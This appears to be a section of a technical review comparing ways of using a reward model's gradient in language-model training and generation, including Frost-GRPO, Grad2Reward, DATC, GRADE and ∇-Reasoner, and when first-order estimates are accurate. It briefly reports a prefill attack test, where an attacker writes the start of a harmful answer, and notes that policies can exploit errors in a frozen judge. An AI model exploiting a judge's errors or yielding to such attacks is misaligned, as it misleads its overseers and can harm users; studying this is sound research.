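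The same experiments are also relevant to the 19 groups without variance. Koyluoglu's method removed between 55% and 96% of such groups, depending on the batch, but the share it removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. In one setting it removed 55% of them and still did worse than GRPO. Having no such groups under Frost-GRPO helps training efficiency, but that alone is little evidence of how good the policy becomes.

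The largest gap in the comparison is that Renard and colleagues' version of GRPO had only the drift penalty to protect it against collapse, a well-known problem. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues show that many policy-gradient methods naturally reduce entropy during training, and that even numerical precision affects how fast this happens. They propose REPO, which changes the advantages to keep entropy under control, and ADAPO, which adjusts how far an update may raise or lower a token's probability. Both led to better final policies that were also easier to train further.

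*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists collapse and falling entropy as the failures that DAPO was designed to fix. DAPO resamples tied groups. This might not have helped GRPO on the copied beginnings, because a second group would probably have been copies too, but it could have helped earlier, while the samples still varied somewhat.

The experiment compares Frost-GRPO with a baseline that collapsed on about two thirds of the sampled prompts, and most of Frost-GRPO's measured advantage comes from avoiding that collapse. Plain GRPO doesn't always fail like this. In Koyluoglu's runs, the share of problems the policy solved at least once in 16 attempts rose slightly during training, from 73.4% to 75.5%. On a task where GRPO's completions stay varied, Frost-GRPO might help much less. It might also combine well with a method for preserving entropy, since it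 only changes which completions enter the group.

### One task and one judge

Infilling is a small part of what Frost Training is meant for. Hongler and colleagues, a group that includes Renard, want to train models on a growing series of Cross-Entropy Games. They value a game by how much learning it improves performance on other games and on outside benchmarks. The Frost experiment didn't measure either kind of improvement. It scored the bridges only with the judge that also supplied the reward, so it can't show whether a human reader or a different model would like them. The story about the kiwi suggests that the judge's preferences are at least sometimes odd.

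Renard and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and call for tests on other games, on larger models and mixture-of-experts models, and with other variants of GRPO. Running time is also an open question. Completions were eight tokens long, so generation took much less time relative to scoring than it would in most practical uses.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or direct extension of the experiment. The closest later work uses either alternative samples or reward gradients, but not both. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* adds completions that the policy didn't write, but takes them from a second model training alongside it and doesn't use a reward gradient. Hu and colleagues use the gradient of a reward model to decide how strongly to reinforce each token in the sampled completions, but don't change the completions themselves.

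## What else has the reward gradient been used for, and did it help?

Most other work on reward gradients does not change the training samples. Some methods use the gradient to assign credit to each token of a sampled completion. Others backpropagate it into the policy's weights, or use it to revise text during generation without any training. Each method beat its main baseline in its developers' own tests, but the gains ranged from negligible to large. A wrong gradient does much more damage in some methods than in others.

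### Sharing out a judge's verdict

GRPO gives every token of a completion the same advantage. Credit assignment keeps the sampled text but lets the advantage vary from token to token. In Grad2Reward, Zhang and colleagues start from a judge that decides whether a completion meets a criterion. If the judge answers True, the software computes the gradient $g_j$ of that answer's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding $e_j$, and gives the token the score

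$$b_j=g_j\cdot e_j$$

This estimates, to first order, how far the log-probability would fall if zeros replaced the token's embedding. A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and each token receives its share of the completion's reward.

Suppose a completion has three tokens with scores of 1, 0 and −1. A softmax with a temperature of 1 gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward. The third token gets a small positive reward, even though it was estimated to make the answer True less likely. The estimate is also doubtful, because no token has an embedding of zero and the judge never received such an input in training.

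The update then credits each token with its return, which is the sum of its own share and the shares of all later tokens. In the example the returns are 1, 0.33 and 0.09. If the harmful token came first and the helpful one last, the returns would be 1, 0.91 and 0.67, so the harmful token would have the highest. Reinforcement learning methods usually leave out earlier rewards, which is harmless when a token can't affect the rewards before it. In Grad2Reward a token can affect earlier rewards, because the shares sum to one and a large share for a later token leaves less for the others. The update is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of the average reward. It also tends to favour early tokens, because the method subtracts the same mean at every position. If every completion in a group met the criterion and all shares were equal, the first half of each completion would get positive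 advantages and the second half negative ones.

The method worked well despite this. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on medical and scientific questions. Two larger models that played no part in training graded the answers. Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and grader, by between 0.4 and 5.4 points. For example, with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the medical test HealthBench, it scored 44.5 and GRPO scored 39.5. It also beat RuscaRL in 20 of the 24 combinations. RuscaRL keeps one score per completion but uses the grading criteria to guide what the policy tries.

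Zhang and colleagues also tried using only the size of the gradient at each token. The GRPO row in their table for this experiment repeats the untrained model's scores, which makes the size-only versions look clearly better than GRPO. In their main results, GRPO averaged 41.7 over the four datasets, compared with 41.3 and 41.9 for the two size-only versions and 44.6 for the full method. Knowing which tokens the judge was sensitive to therefore didn't help on average, and the full method's gain came entirely from also using the direction in which those tokens moved the verdict.

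Grad2Reward reportedly reached GRPO's best performance in a little over half as many steps. Each step takes more compute, however, because the algorithm runs a separate backward pass for every criterion that a completion meets, and a question usually has several criteria.

P2T, the method of Wu and colleagues, replaces the zero vector with the embedding of a nearly meaningless token, which has at least appeared in the reward model's input. They take the gradient from a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. P2T raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 11.5 points compared with rewarding only the outcome, and it raised a vision-language model's accuracy on MathVista by 4.9 points. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 11.5-point gain amounts to three or four problems.

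Neither method accounts for what the policy might have written instead. Making a token more likely takes probability away from its alternatives, so a token that helped the score can still be the wrong one to reinforce if a likely alternative would have helped more.

### Comparing each token with its alternatives

Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), which Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, makes this comparison. It uses what they call a local linear reward model, which gives each possible token $v$ at position $j$ the same first-order estimate that Frost-GRPO uses to rank replacements. Subtracting the estimate's average under the policy's probabilities $p_j$ gives

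$$C_j(v)=\Big(W_v-\sum_u p_j(u)\,W_u\Big)\cdot\nabla_{e_j}R(y)$$

which is the estimated advantage of writing $v$ over writing whatever the policy would typically put there. Hu and colleagues then work out how fast the estimated reward changes when the update makes the sampled token more likely. With $\sigma$ for the scale of the rewards in the group, the answer is

$$d_j=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p_j(y_j)\,C_j(y_j)-\sum_v p_j(v)^2\,C_j(v)\Big]$$

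Suppose the policy sampled a token with probability 0.6, and the only alternative, with probability 0.4, has an estimated reward higher by $\sigma$. Then $d_j$ is −0.19, so reinforcing the sampled token would lower the estimated reward. If the sampled token had probability 0.99, $d_j$ would be only −0.0002. The gradient therefore has almost no influence where the policy is nearly certain, and very unlikely alternatives barely affect $d_j$. This works much like Frost-GRPO's probability gate, but without a sharp threshold.

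The weight of each token in the update is

$$w_j=L\,\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{A\,d_j}{\tau}\right)$$

where $A$ is the completion's advantage and $L$ its length. In the experiments, the software first standardises $d_j$ within the completion and then sets the temperature $\tau$ so that every weight lies between 1/4 and 4. The weights average one. In a good completion, the tokens that the gradient favours get more reinforcement. In a bad one, the tokens it disfavours get more suppression. When a completion wrongly identified a search engine as Google from a few initials, for example, the word "Google" got extra suppression. A wrong gradient can put the emphasis on the wrong tokens, by a factor of up to four, but it can't turn reinforcement into suppression.

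Hu and colleagues compared the methods by training Qwen3-14B-Base for 250 updates with each, after a short round of supervised training. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are how often a separate judge, GPT-4.1, prefers the policy's answers to reference answers, and the MT-Bench score is a grade out of ten.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
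| None (starting model) | 7.00 | 3.15 | 6.53 | 3.75 |
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 | 10.87 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 | 7.66 | 10.96 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 | 7.99 | 13.35 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 | 7.51 | 10.73 |
| DATC without the direction term | 1.53 | 1.23 | 2.71 | −4.02 |

The shuffled version uses the same weights in each completion but assigns them to random positions. It did worse than GRPO, so uneven weights are harmful in themselves. DATC gains 17 points on AlpacaEval by putting the weights in the right places, which is good evidence that the reward model's gradient contains information about individual tokens.

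The last row is a poor test of whether the gradient's direction matters, although its result is even more dramatic. This version replaces $d_j$ with the product of the two gradients' lengths, which is never negative, and still multiplies it by the advantage. In a bad completion, the largest weights therefore go to the tokens with the smallest product, which include those the policy was nearly certain of, such as "York" after "New". Suppressing such tokens up to four times as strongly as GRPO does could well damage the policy's basic command of language, and the policy did end up far worse than the starting model. The result shows that this rule is destructive, but not that a gradient is uninformative without its direction.

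P2T performed about as well as GRPO in these tests, so its gains in mathematics did not carry over to a reward model trained on preferences. However, Hu and colleagues ran P2T themselves on a different kind of task, and its inventors might have tuned it better.

DATC's lead on AlpacaEval was much smaller with other starting models. It was 2.9 points with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 5.5 with the instruction-tuned version. With the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B it was 0.9, less than the standard deviation of 1.6 across DATC's three random seeds. Hu and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for GRPO. On Qwen3-14B-Base, though, human evaluators agreed with the automatic judge. Seven of them voted for the best of four anonymous answers to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 17%, P2T 15%, and RED 3%. RED credits each token with the change it makes to the reward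 model's score for the partial answer.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the formula for $d_j$, which treats every position's logits as independent, still holds when all positions share the policy's weights. Over 100 batches, the advantage it predicted for DATC over GRPO correlated at 0.62 with the advantage computed from the actual change in weights. But the latter is a first-order estimate from the same reward gradient, so the check doesn't show that the real reward rose as predicted.

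### Does better credit pay for itself?

A method that learns more from each update can still do worse overall if each update takes too much computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with step rewards in 1,668 training runs on mathematics. The policy writes several continuations from each of five points in a solution, and the share that end in the right answer measures how promising the solution was at that point. This doesn't use a reward gradient. With these step rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.5 points higher than with plain GRPO after the same number of updates. It scored 7.8 points lower after the same training time, and 14.3 points lower after generating the same number of tokens, because 91% of its tokens went into continuations.

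Reward gradients avoid most of this computation. DATC took 5.7 to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO, enough for at most 23 GRPO updates beyond the 250 that were run. Those extra updates would probably not have closed the 12-point gap.

Singh and colleagues also report a more worrying result for gradient-based credit. They compared the direction of the step reward's updates with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. With a high weight, the step reward lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, even though the agreement between the two directions stayed above 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So even credit that points in the right direction can do harm if training relies on it too heavily. DATC's results fit this. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 41.49 with a maximum weight of 2 to 49.57 with 4, then fell to 45.96 with 8.

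### Training the policy through soft tokens

Sampling a token normally stops a gradient from passing from the reward into the policy's weights. Direct backpropagation gets around this by replacing the sampled token with a mixture of tokens. The usual way to make the mixture is the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde y_v=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_v+g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u\exp\big((\ell_u+g_u)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the policy's logit for token $v$, and $g_v$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the token with the highest $\ell_v+g_v$ an exact sample from the policy. The formula replaces the choice of a single token with weights that add up to one, and the scorer receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Since the noise doesn't depend on the policy, this average is a smooth function of the policy's parameters, and ordinary backpropagation can run from the reward to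 those parameters.

The temperature $\tau$ determines how close the mixture is to a real token. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their noisy logits differ by 1, a temperature of 0.1 gives them weights of 99.995% and 0.005%, while a temperature of 2 gives them 62% and 38%. A low temperature makes the gradient less biased but noisier.

The scorer has never been trained on mixtures. Straight-through estimation therefore uses the mixture only in the backward pass and gives the scorer the real token, in the form

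$$y^{\text{ST}}=o+\tilde y-\operatorname{sg}(\tilde y)$$

where $o$ is the one-hot vector of the token with the largest weight, and $\operatorname{sg}$ tells the software to treat what is inside as a constant. The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, and only $\tilde y$ has a derivative in the backward pass.

Hu and colleagues' derivation makes it clear what such a gradient does. They use the policy's own probabilities as the mixture and hold the sampled text fixed. The gradient with respect to the policy's weights is then

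$$\sum_j\sum_v p_j(v)\,C_j(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<j})$$

This has the form of REINFORCE, but it sums over every token in the vocabulary at every position and uses the first-order estimate $C_j(v)$ instead of a real score. The policy therefore learns from many single-token changes that the scorer has never scored. If the estimate for a token is +3 but the true change is −1, as for token B in the earlier example, direct backpropagation makes the token more likely, while Frost-GRPO scores the change and discards it.

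*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used this approach to train Qwen3-4B to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward model was a sentiment classifier with the same vocabulary, trained on other reviews. After 250 updates, the straight-through version averaged a reward of 0.763 on held-out reviews, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method with clipped updates. The version that gives the reward model mixtures averaged 0.590. Its reward on mixtures during training had stayed near 0.35, so a mixture's score can be a poor guide to the score of real text. Its gradients were also unstable.

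Nel attributes the straight-through version's success to its steadier gradients, which had a standard deviation of 0.003 compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE. That comparison is hard to interpret without the average gradient size, since smaller gradients would also have a smaller spread. The steadiness also came with bias. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5, but it had only reached 1.82 when training ended, so the gradient was still that of a very blurred mixture.

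GRADE's policy also moved much further from the starting model, ending 10 to 12 away on the measure used in the drift penalty, while REINFORCE's stayed near zero. The stated objective is the reward minus 0.1 times this distance. If the reported distance is the one in the objective, GRADE's penalty was 1.0 to 1.2, which is more than its reward, and REINFORCE did better on the objective that both methods were meant to maximise. The classifier that supplied the reward also supplied the test scores, so the scores can't show whether the reviews were good. GRADE is evidence that backpropagation can raise a learned reward quickly, but not yet that it produces better text than policy gradients.

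Training on estimated rewards predates today's language models. In 2020, Lin and colleagues introduced TaylorGAN, which trains a text generator against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated sentences from human ones. For each sampled sentence, TaylorGAN estimates the rewards of neighbouring sentences that differ in one token, without running the discriminator on them. It then trains the generator on these estimates as well as the sampled sentence's reward. Lin and colleagues could train with smaller batches and without first teaching the generator to imitate human text. TaylorGAN also outperformed earlier generators trained against a discriminator on several measures of quality and diversity.

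TaylorGAN's discriminator kept learning, so if a faulty estimate led the generator to write bad sentences, the discriminator could learn to reject them. A frozen judge lacks this protection, so a policy can keep exploiting an error in the judge's gradient.

### Revising the text during generation

The gradient can also improve an answer without any training. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, do this for mathematics problems. The model first writes a complete solution $y$. The software then treats the logits behind its tokens as adjustable numbers and takes several gradient steps to increase

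$$\lambda\,r(y)+\log\pi(y)$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets its importance. Straight-through estimation connects the logits to both networks. The second term keeps the solution close to text that the model finds likely, because a high reward is less trustworthy elsewhere.

The software uses only the first token of the revised text, which it draws from the adjusted logits. If this token differs from the original, the model writes a new continuation from it, and the reward model scores the result. The software keeps the new token only if the new solution scores strictly higher. It then moves to the next position, skipping tokens where the model is confident or the gradient is small, and stops once the model has written eight solutions.

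The rejection step works like strict-improvement acceptance in Frost-GRPO, except that the continuation always fits the new token, which avoids mismatches like "Los York". But the model samples the continuation at random, so the step may accept a new token because its continuation happened to be good rather than because the token itself is better.

The results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B model, in percent of problems solved, were as follows.

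| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, always the likeliest token | 71.2 | 43.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Most common answer among eight | 76.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Best of eight by reward | 77.8 | 55.9 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| ∇-Reasoner | 80.4 | 56.8 | 26.6 | 20.0 |

Wang and colleagues report an improvement of more than 20% over a single solution on a hard benchmark, but most of that comes from generating eight solutions. Their method gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points over the best of eight across three models. On AIME 2025, taking the most common answer, which needs no reward model, did better than their method for both Qwen models.

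They also claim up to 40.2% fewer model calls than the sampling methods. They count a pass over a whole solution and the generation of a single token as one call each, assuming that both would take about equally long on perfectly parallel hardware. The saving in actual computation is probably smaller.

The rejection rate is the clearest evidence that the gradient helps. With the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 28.9% of ∇-Reasoner's proposals failed to improve the reward, compared with 66.5% of fresh samples. We would expect about 66% of fresh samples to fail by chance, because the $k$-th independent sample has a $1/k$ probability of being the best so far, which averages 34% over eight samples. However, ∇-Reasoner's proposals also keep the beginning of a solution that has already won earlier comparisons, while fresh samples are generated from scratch. A fair control would redraw tokens at the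 same positions without using the gradient.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding the right amount of random noise to each gradient step eventually makes the text follow the distribution that reinforcement learning with a drift penalty aims for. The proof assumes that text can vary continuously and that the process runs for a very long time. The actual method takes a limited number of steps, adds no noise, and returns to real tokens, so the theorem explains the choice of objective but doesn't guarantee the results.

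*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested its method, GGRO, with and without the gradient. The language model writes normally until it is very uncertain about the next token. GGRO then inserts the token that the reward gradient ranks highest, and the model continues to the next uncertain point. GGRO repeats this a few times and keeps the resulting segment with the highest exact score from the reward model. The control sampled segments from the language model's own distribution and selected among them in the same way.

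The gradient made the largest difference on a safety test in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer. The attack succeeded 26% of the time with the gradient and 38% without it. On two sets of reasoning questions, the gradient raised accuracy less, from 93.0% to 95.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 52.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro. This makes sense because the model seldom refuses by itself after a harmful opening, so its own samples include few refusals to select, while its samples on ordinary questions already include good answers. For Frost-GRPO, this suggests that the gradient should matter most when the policy has collapsed or rarely writes anything good, and little when its samples are already varied.

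The same tests include SEA, a method that moves the logits of the whole text along a noisy reward gradient. It made Llama 3.1 8B safer but lowered its average helpfulness grade from 8.03 to 7.34. With Llama 3.2 3B and a weaker reward model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 39.5% to 30.7%. Lin and Zhang attribute the drop to incoherent text. GGRO raised the MMLU-Pro score to 44.6% with the same reward models, which suggests that the harm comes more from applying the gradient to the whole text at once than from the gradient itself.

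### Where errors in the gradient end up

The methods differ mainly in what happens when the gradient gives a wrong estimate. An exact score can remove the error before it has any effect, but only if it is computed on the text chosen using the gradient, because a score for the original completion doesn't test the estimate.

| Method | Where the gradient enters | Exact score for the recommended change? | Resulting bias |
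|---|---|---|---|
| Frost-GRPO | Choice of replacement tokens | Yes, for every candidate | The group contains text that the policy didn't sample |
| Grad2Reward | Each token's share of the reward | No, only for the original completion | Misplaced credit, with a tilt towards early tokens |
| P2T | Each token's credit | No, only for the original completion | Misplaced credit within the completion |
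| DATC | Each token's weight, from 1/4 to 4 | No, only for the original completion | Misplaced emphasis, but never a change of sign |
| GRADE | The update to the policy's weights | No | The policy follows the gradient of a blurred version of the reward |
| TaylorGAN | Rewards of neighbouring sentences | No | Errors in the estimates become errors in the reward |
| ∇-Reasoner | Logits of the next token | Yes, after the model rewrites the continuation | None in the weights, but the output favours text that the reward model overrates |
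| GGRO | Choice of inserted tokens | Yes, for every segment | None in the weights, but the output favours text that the reward model overrates |

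## When does the gradient predict what changing a token will do?

Exact scoring can remove bad suggestions but can't recover good ones that the gradient missed. How useful the gradient is therefore depends on how closely its estimates follow the judge's exact scores, whether or not those scores reflect good writing. In short completions, choosing tokens by the gradient led to larger improvements than choosing the policy's most likely tokens, and the gradient worked best when the policy's probabilities had already narrowed the choice. There is much less evidence for completions of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

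### Why a straight line can miss

Let $\Delta=W_v-W_{y_j}$ be the step from the current token's embedding to the new one's. If the reward depends on the completion only as context, the exact change is the average slope along this step:

$$R(y^{j\to v})-R(y)=\int_0^1\Delta\cdot\nabla_{e_j}R(e_j+t\Delta)\,dt$$

The first-order estimate uses the slope at $t=0$ for the whole step, so the worst errors tend to come from replacement tokens that are far from the original in embedding space, at positions where the reward is strongly curved.

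Saturation is a common form of curvature. Suppose a judge answers True with probability $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the reward is $\log\sigma(z)$, whose slope in $z$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, and replacing one word moves $z$ steadily from −2 to 5. The gradient estimate of the gain is 6.2 nats, but the true gain is 2.1 nats. For the reverse replacement, the estimated loss is 0.05 nats, but the true loss is again 2.1 nats.

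This distortion doesn't affect the order of candidates from the same completion, since a larger rise in $z$ always gives a larger reward. But Frost-GRPO ranks candidates from all the parents together, and the estimated reward in this example would be about +4, although a log-probability can't exceed zero. Estimating the change in $z$ first and then converting it to a log-probability would avoid the error here.

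Estimates can also be far too small. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) reports three word replacements for a small recurrent network that classifies film reviews. Each estimate had the right sign, but the network's loss fell by about 11, 25 and 306 times as much as estimated. In the most extreme case, it fell from 0.4457 to 0.0782, against an estimated fall of 0.0012. Errors that vary this much in proportion could change a ranking, but the three examples come from different texts and stages of training, so they don't show whether the ranking within each text was right.

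Gradients at points between token embeddings can be informative, even though the model was never trained on such inputs. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover prompts of up to ten random tokens from a small model's output probabilities. Gradient descent on the embeddings, with each gradient taken at the point the search had reached, recovered 24.6% of the prompts exactly. A similar method that took each gradient at the nearest real tokens recovered 14.1%. The methods may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a gradient at the current token misses information available further along the step. Frost-GRPO can't get that information without much more computation, because each candidate would need its own backward pass.

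Changes at several positions cause a further error, as in the example of "New York" and "Los Angeles". To second order, the joint effect of changes $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ includes the term

$$\Delta_i^\top\,\frac{\partial^2R}{\partial e_i\,\partial e_j}\,\Delta_j$$

This term is missing from both individual estimates and from the exact score of either change made alone. Methods that adjust many positions at once, such as DATC and GRADE, rely on the term being small.

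### Four ways to choose a token

Renard and colleagues tested the gradient's ranking before any training, on 128 stories held out of the training data. For each story, the policy wrote $K$ completions and the software computed all the estimates once. Each of four rules then selected $D$ changes, and the judge scored the selected changes exactly. All four rules used the same completions, so any difference in the results comes from the selection.

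| Rule | Share of parents improved, $K=8$, $D=128$ | Best score in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Random change | Near 0 | No better than without replacement |
| Most probable token under the policy | About 0.78 | Below both gradient rules |
| Gradient alone | About 0.10 | Second |
| Gradient with the probability gate | About 0.35 | Highest |

The gated gradient led the next-best rule by about 1 nat with a budget of one change and by about 2 nats with a budget of 128. Choosing the most probable tokens improved about six in eight parents, compared with about three for the gated gradient, but its gains were small. Only one token can be the most probable at each position, so a larger budget spreads this rule's changes across more positions and completions. The gradient rules can place many changes at one sensitive position.

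Fewer but larger gains give a better result on this measure because only the best completion counts. If the best parent scores −180 and six parents gain 1 nat each, the best score can't rise above −179. A single gain of 5 nats for the best parent would raise it to −175. However, the six small gains would raise the group's mean by 0.75 nats, and the single large gain would raise it by only 0.63. Renard and colleagues argue that the best score is what matters for training, because GRPO benefits from a high maximum. But they don't report the group's mean after replacement, and every accepted change alters the advantages.

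The gradient rules also have an advantage in this comparison because they favour the best parents, where any gain raises the best score directly, while the most-probable rule ignores the parents' scores. This can't be the main reason for the result. Renard and colleagues also varied the group size from 1 to 32 with a budget of eight. With a group of one, every rule has to change the same completion, yet the gated gradient's lead was about the same as in larger groups. This is the best evidence that the judge's gradient helps to pick the right token, not just the right parent.

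### Why the gate helps so much

Renard and colleagues varied the gate's threshold in a larger test with 2,048 prompts. Thresholds of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ gave the highest best scores at every budget, and the differences between the two were well within the statistical uncertainty. These two thresholds are the strictest, since a higher threshold excludes more tokens, although Renard and colleagues describe them as the least restrictive. Stricter gates also raised the share of selected changes that improved on their parents. As the threshold fell towards $10^{-12}$, the results approached those of the gradient alone.

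At a threshold of $10^{-2}$, fewer than 100 tokens can pass at each position. Using the gradient to choose tokens therefore worked as well with a short list of plausible tokens as with thousands more candidates, but it worked less well with the whole vocabulary of about 150,000. One explanation is that the straight-line estimate is less reliable for tokens that make little sense in their context. The judge was trained on little text of this kind, so its output may be more erratic there.

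A second explanation is specific to infilling. The estimates in these tests left out the new token's own log-probability, so they were far too high for tokens to which the judge assigns very low probability. Before training, the policy and the judge are the same model with different prompts, so the gate removes many of the tokens with the largest errors. Some of the gate's benefit may therefore come from compensating for the missing term. Repeating the test with that term included, with and without the gate, would separate the two explanations. If the second explanation accounts for most of the benefit, the gate would improve the ranking less for rewards that depend on the completion only as context, such as reverse prompting or a one-word verdict.

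In their interpretability experiments, Cardoso and colleagues used a reward of this kind, the activation of a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. To test the estimate, they revisited earlier searches for 50 features and generated 128 new token replacements for each recorded prompt. They drew half from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and half from the model's own next-token probabilities.

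Within the gradient's top 1,024, improvements were almost equally common at every rank, but the largest ones were concentrated near the top. This fits the Frost result, where the gradient produced few but large improvements. Many improvements that came from the model's own probabilities had very low gradient ranks, so a search that used only the gradient would have missed them. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

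The two sources of suggestions therefore complement each other. Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, uses both. On 70.4% of 486 features, it reached a higher activation than a search guided only by the gradient. ADAPT also starts from better prompts, so combining the two sources may not explain all of the improvement.

Their other tests give less support to the idea that the gradient needs plausible text. Searches that started from text written by the model beat searches that started from random tokens in only 62% of cases. Adding a penalty for improbable text made the search worse, and larger penalties did more harm. This is compatible with the result for the gate, because a penalty changes the goal of the search, while a gate only limits which tokens it can choose. But it is a reason to doubt that plausible text helps when the reward doesn't depend on plausibility.

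### When the policy writes the rest

The estimates so far describe a change to one token with all the others held fixed, but a policy that writes a different token will usually continue differently as well. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) studies how much is lost when a gradient leaves out this effect. It focuses on the value gradient, which describes how the expected final reward would change if the policy's internal state at some token were slightly different.

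The internal state at one token affects later tokens by two routes. One runs through attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text, and is differentiable. The other runs through the sampled token, which the policy then reads as input, and sampling blocks the gradient there. Ordinary backpropagation in GRPO covers only the first route. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing part at position $t$ by

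$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log V}}$$

where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that position, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ is a constant that depends on the embeddings. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the entropies of 0.58 and 0.12 that Renard and colleagues measured after training give bounds of $0.22\,C$ for Frost-GRPO's policy and $0.10\,C$ for GRPO's. The bound is tighter for the collapsed policy because a policy that nearly always writes the same token makes few choices for the gradient to miss.

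The argument works for very small changes, which rarely affect what a near-certain policy writes next. Replacing a whole token is a larger change, and it can change the continuation completely even if the entropy is low both before and after the replacement. For example, a policy may be almost certain to write "York" after "New" and almost certain to write "Angeles" after "Los".

Asadulaev and colleagues also prove that the errors accumulate along the text. If each later position contributes an error of at most $\epsilon$ and each step backwards can enlarge an error by a factor of $a$, the total over $n$ later tokens is at most

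$$\epsilon\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{n-1})$$

With $a=0.9$, the total never exceeds $10\,\epsilon$. With $a=1.01$ and 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 2 million times $\epsilon$, which is too large to be useful. Whether the gradient remains accurate over long texts therefore depends on $a$, which the theorem doesn't determine.

The experiments by Asadulaev and colleagues don't settle this either. They trained 20 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion weights to copy a label, A, B, C or D, from the prompt. A score based on their theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with how much each checkpoint improved. But the answer is a single token, so errors could not accumulate over a long text. They describe the set-up as controlled and partly toy-like.

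Frost-GRPO's estimates and exact scores don't have this gap, because both keep the old continuation.

### Evidence from robot control

Robotics researchers have studied a similar choice in more detail, because some physics simulators are differentiable. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to estimate how a controller should change. One, the first-order method, averages the simulator's gradients over random trials. The other, a form of REINFORCE, uses only the trials' final scores.

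In smooth systems, the first-order method often gives less noisy estimates and learns faster than the score-based method. It did so when one block pushed another through a soft spring, but did worse than the score-based method when the spring was 100 times as stiff. Its estimates also became the noisier of the two in long enough simulations of a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which small differences grow quickly.

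The first-order method fails completely when the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, because the gradient is zero at every sampled point even though moving towards the threshold would raise the average reward. A steep ramp is almost as bad. Suppose the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, and the samples are spread around the ramp with a standard deviation of 1. The true slope of the average reward is about 0.4, but only one sample in 250 lands on the ramp. A batch of 100 samples has a 67% chance of missing the ramp entirely, in which case the estimate is exactly zero with no visible noise. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

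A judge can behave like the ramp if its verdict depends on whether a completion contains a particular fact. The gradients at many different completions may then be small and consistent without showing which token would change the verdict. Low noise is therefore poor evidence that a gradient is accurate, which further weakens the argument that GRADE worked because its gradients were steady.

*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments and found the same bias near sudden collisions and friction. In standard simulated robot tasks, however, noise was a larger problem than bias, even with contacts made 10 to 50 times as stiff. Combining the two estimates at each time step, with more weight on the less noisy one, worked well without a test for bias.

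They also devised such a test, which compares how much the rewards vary with how much the gradients vary. If nearby samples have very different rewards but almost identical gradients, the gradients don't account for the differences in reward, and the method falls back on the scores. Frost-GRPO could use a similar check without extra judge passes, because it already has an estimate and an exact score for every candidate. If the exact changes varied widely while the estimates hardly did, the software could select more candidates by the policy's probabilities instead.

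The warning about chaos applies less directly to a judge. In a simulator, the chain of derivatives gets longer with every time step. A judge processes the finished completion in one pass, using the same number of layers for 8 tokens as for 8,000. The chain would grow with the length of the text only if a method also backpropagated through the steps in which the policy generated each token.

### Accurate scores with inaccurate slopes

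A network can predict rewards accurately and still have a useless gradient. Adding $0.01\sin(1000a)$ to a function of $a$ changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, examine this problem for controllers that learn from a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The controller improves by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. If $\hat Q$ is the critic's prediction, the error in the controller's update is at most

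$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big\lVert\nabla_aQ(s,a)-\nabla_a\hat Q(s,a)\big\rVert$$

where $L$ limits how strongly the controller's weights affect its actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The bound depends on the error in the slope, and the error in the predicted reward doesn't appear in it.

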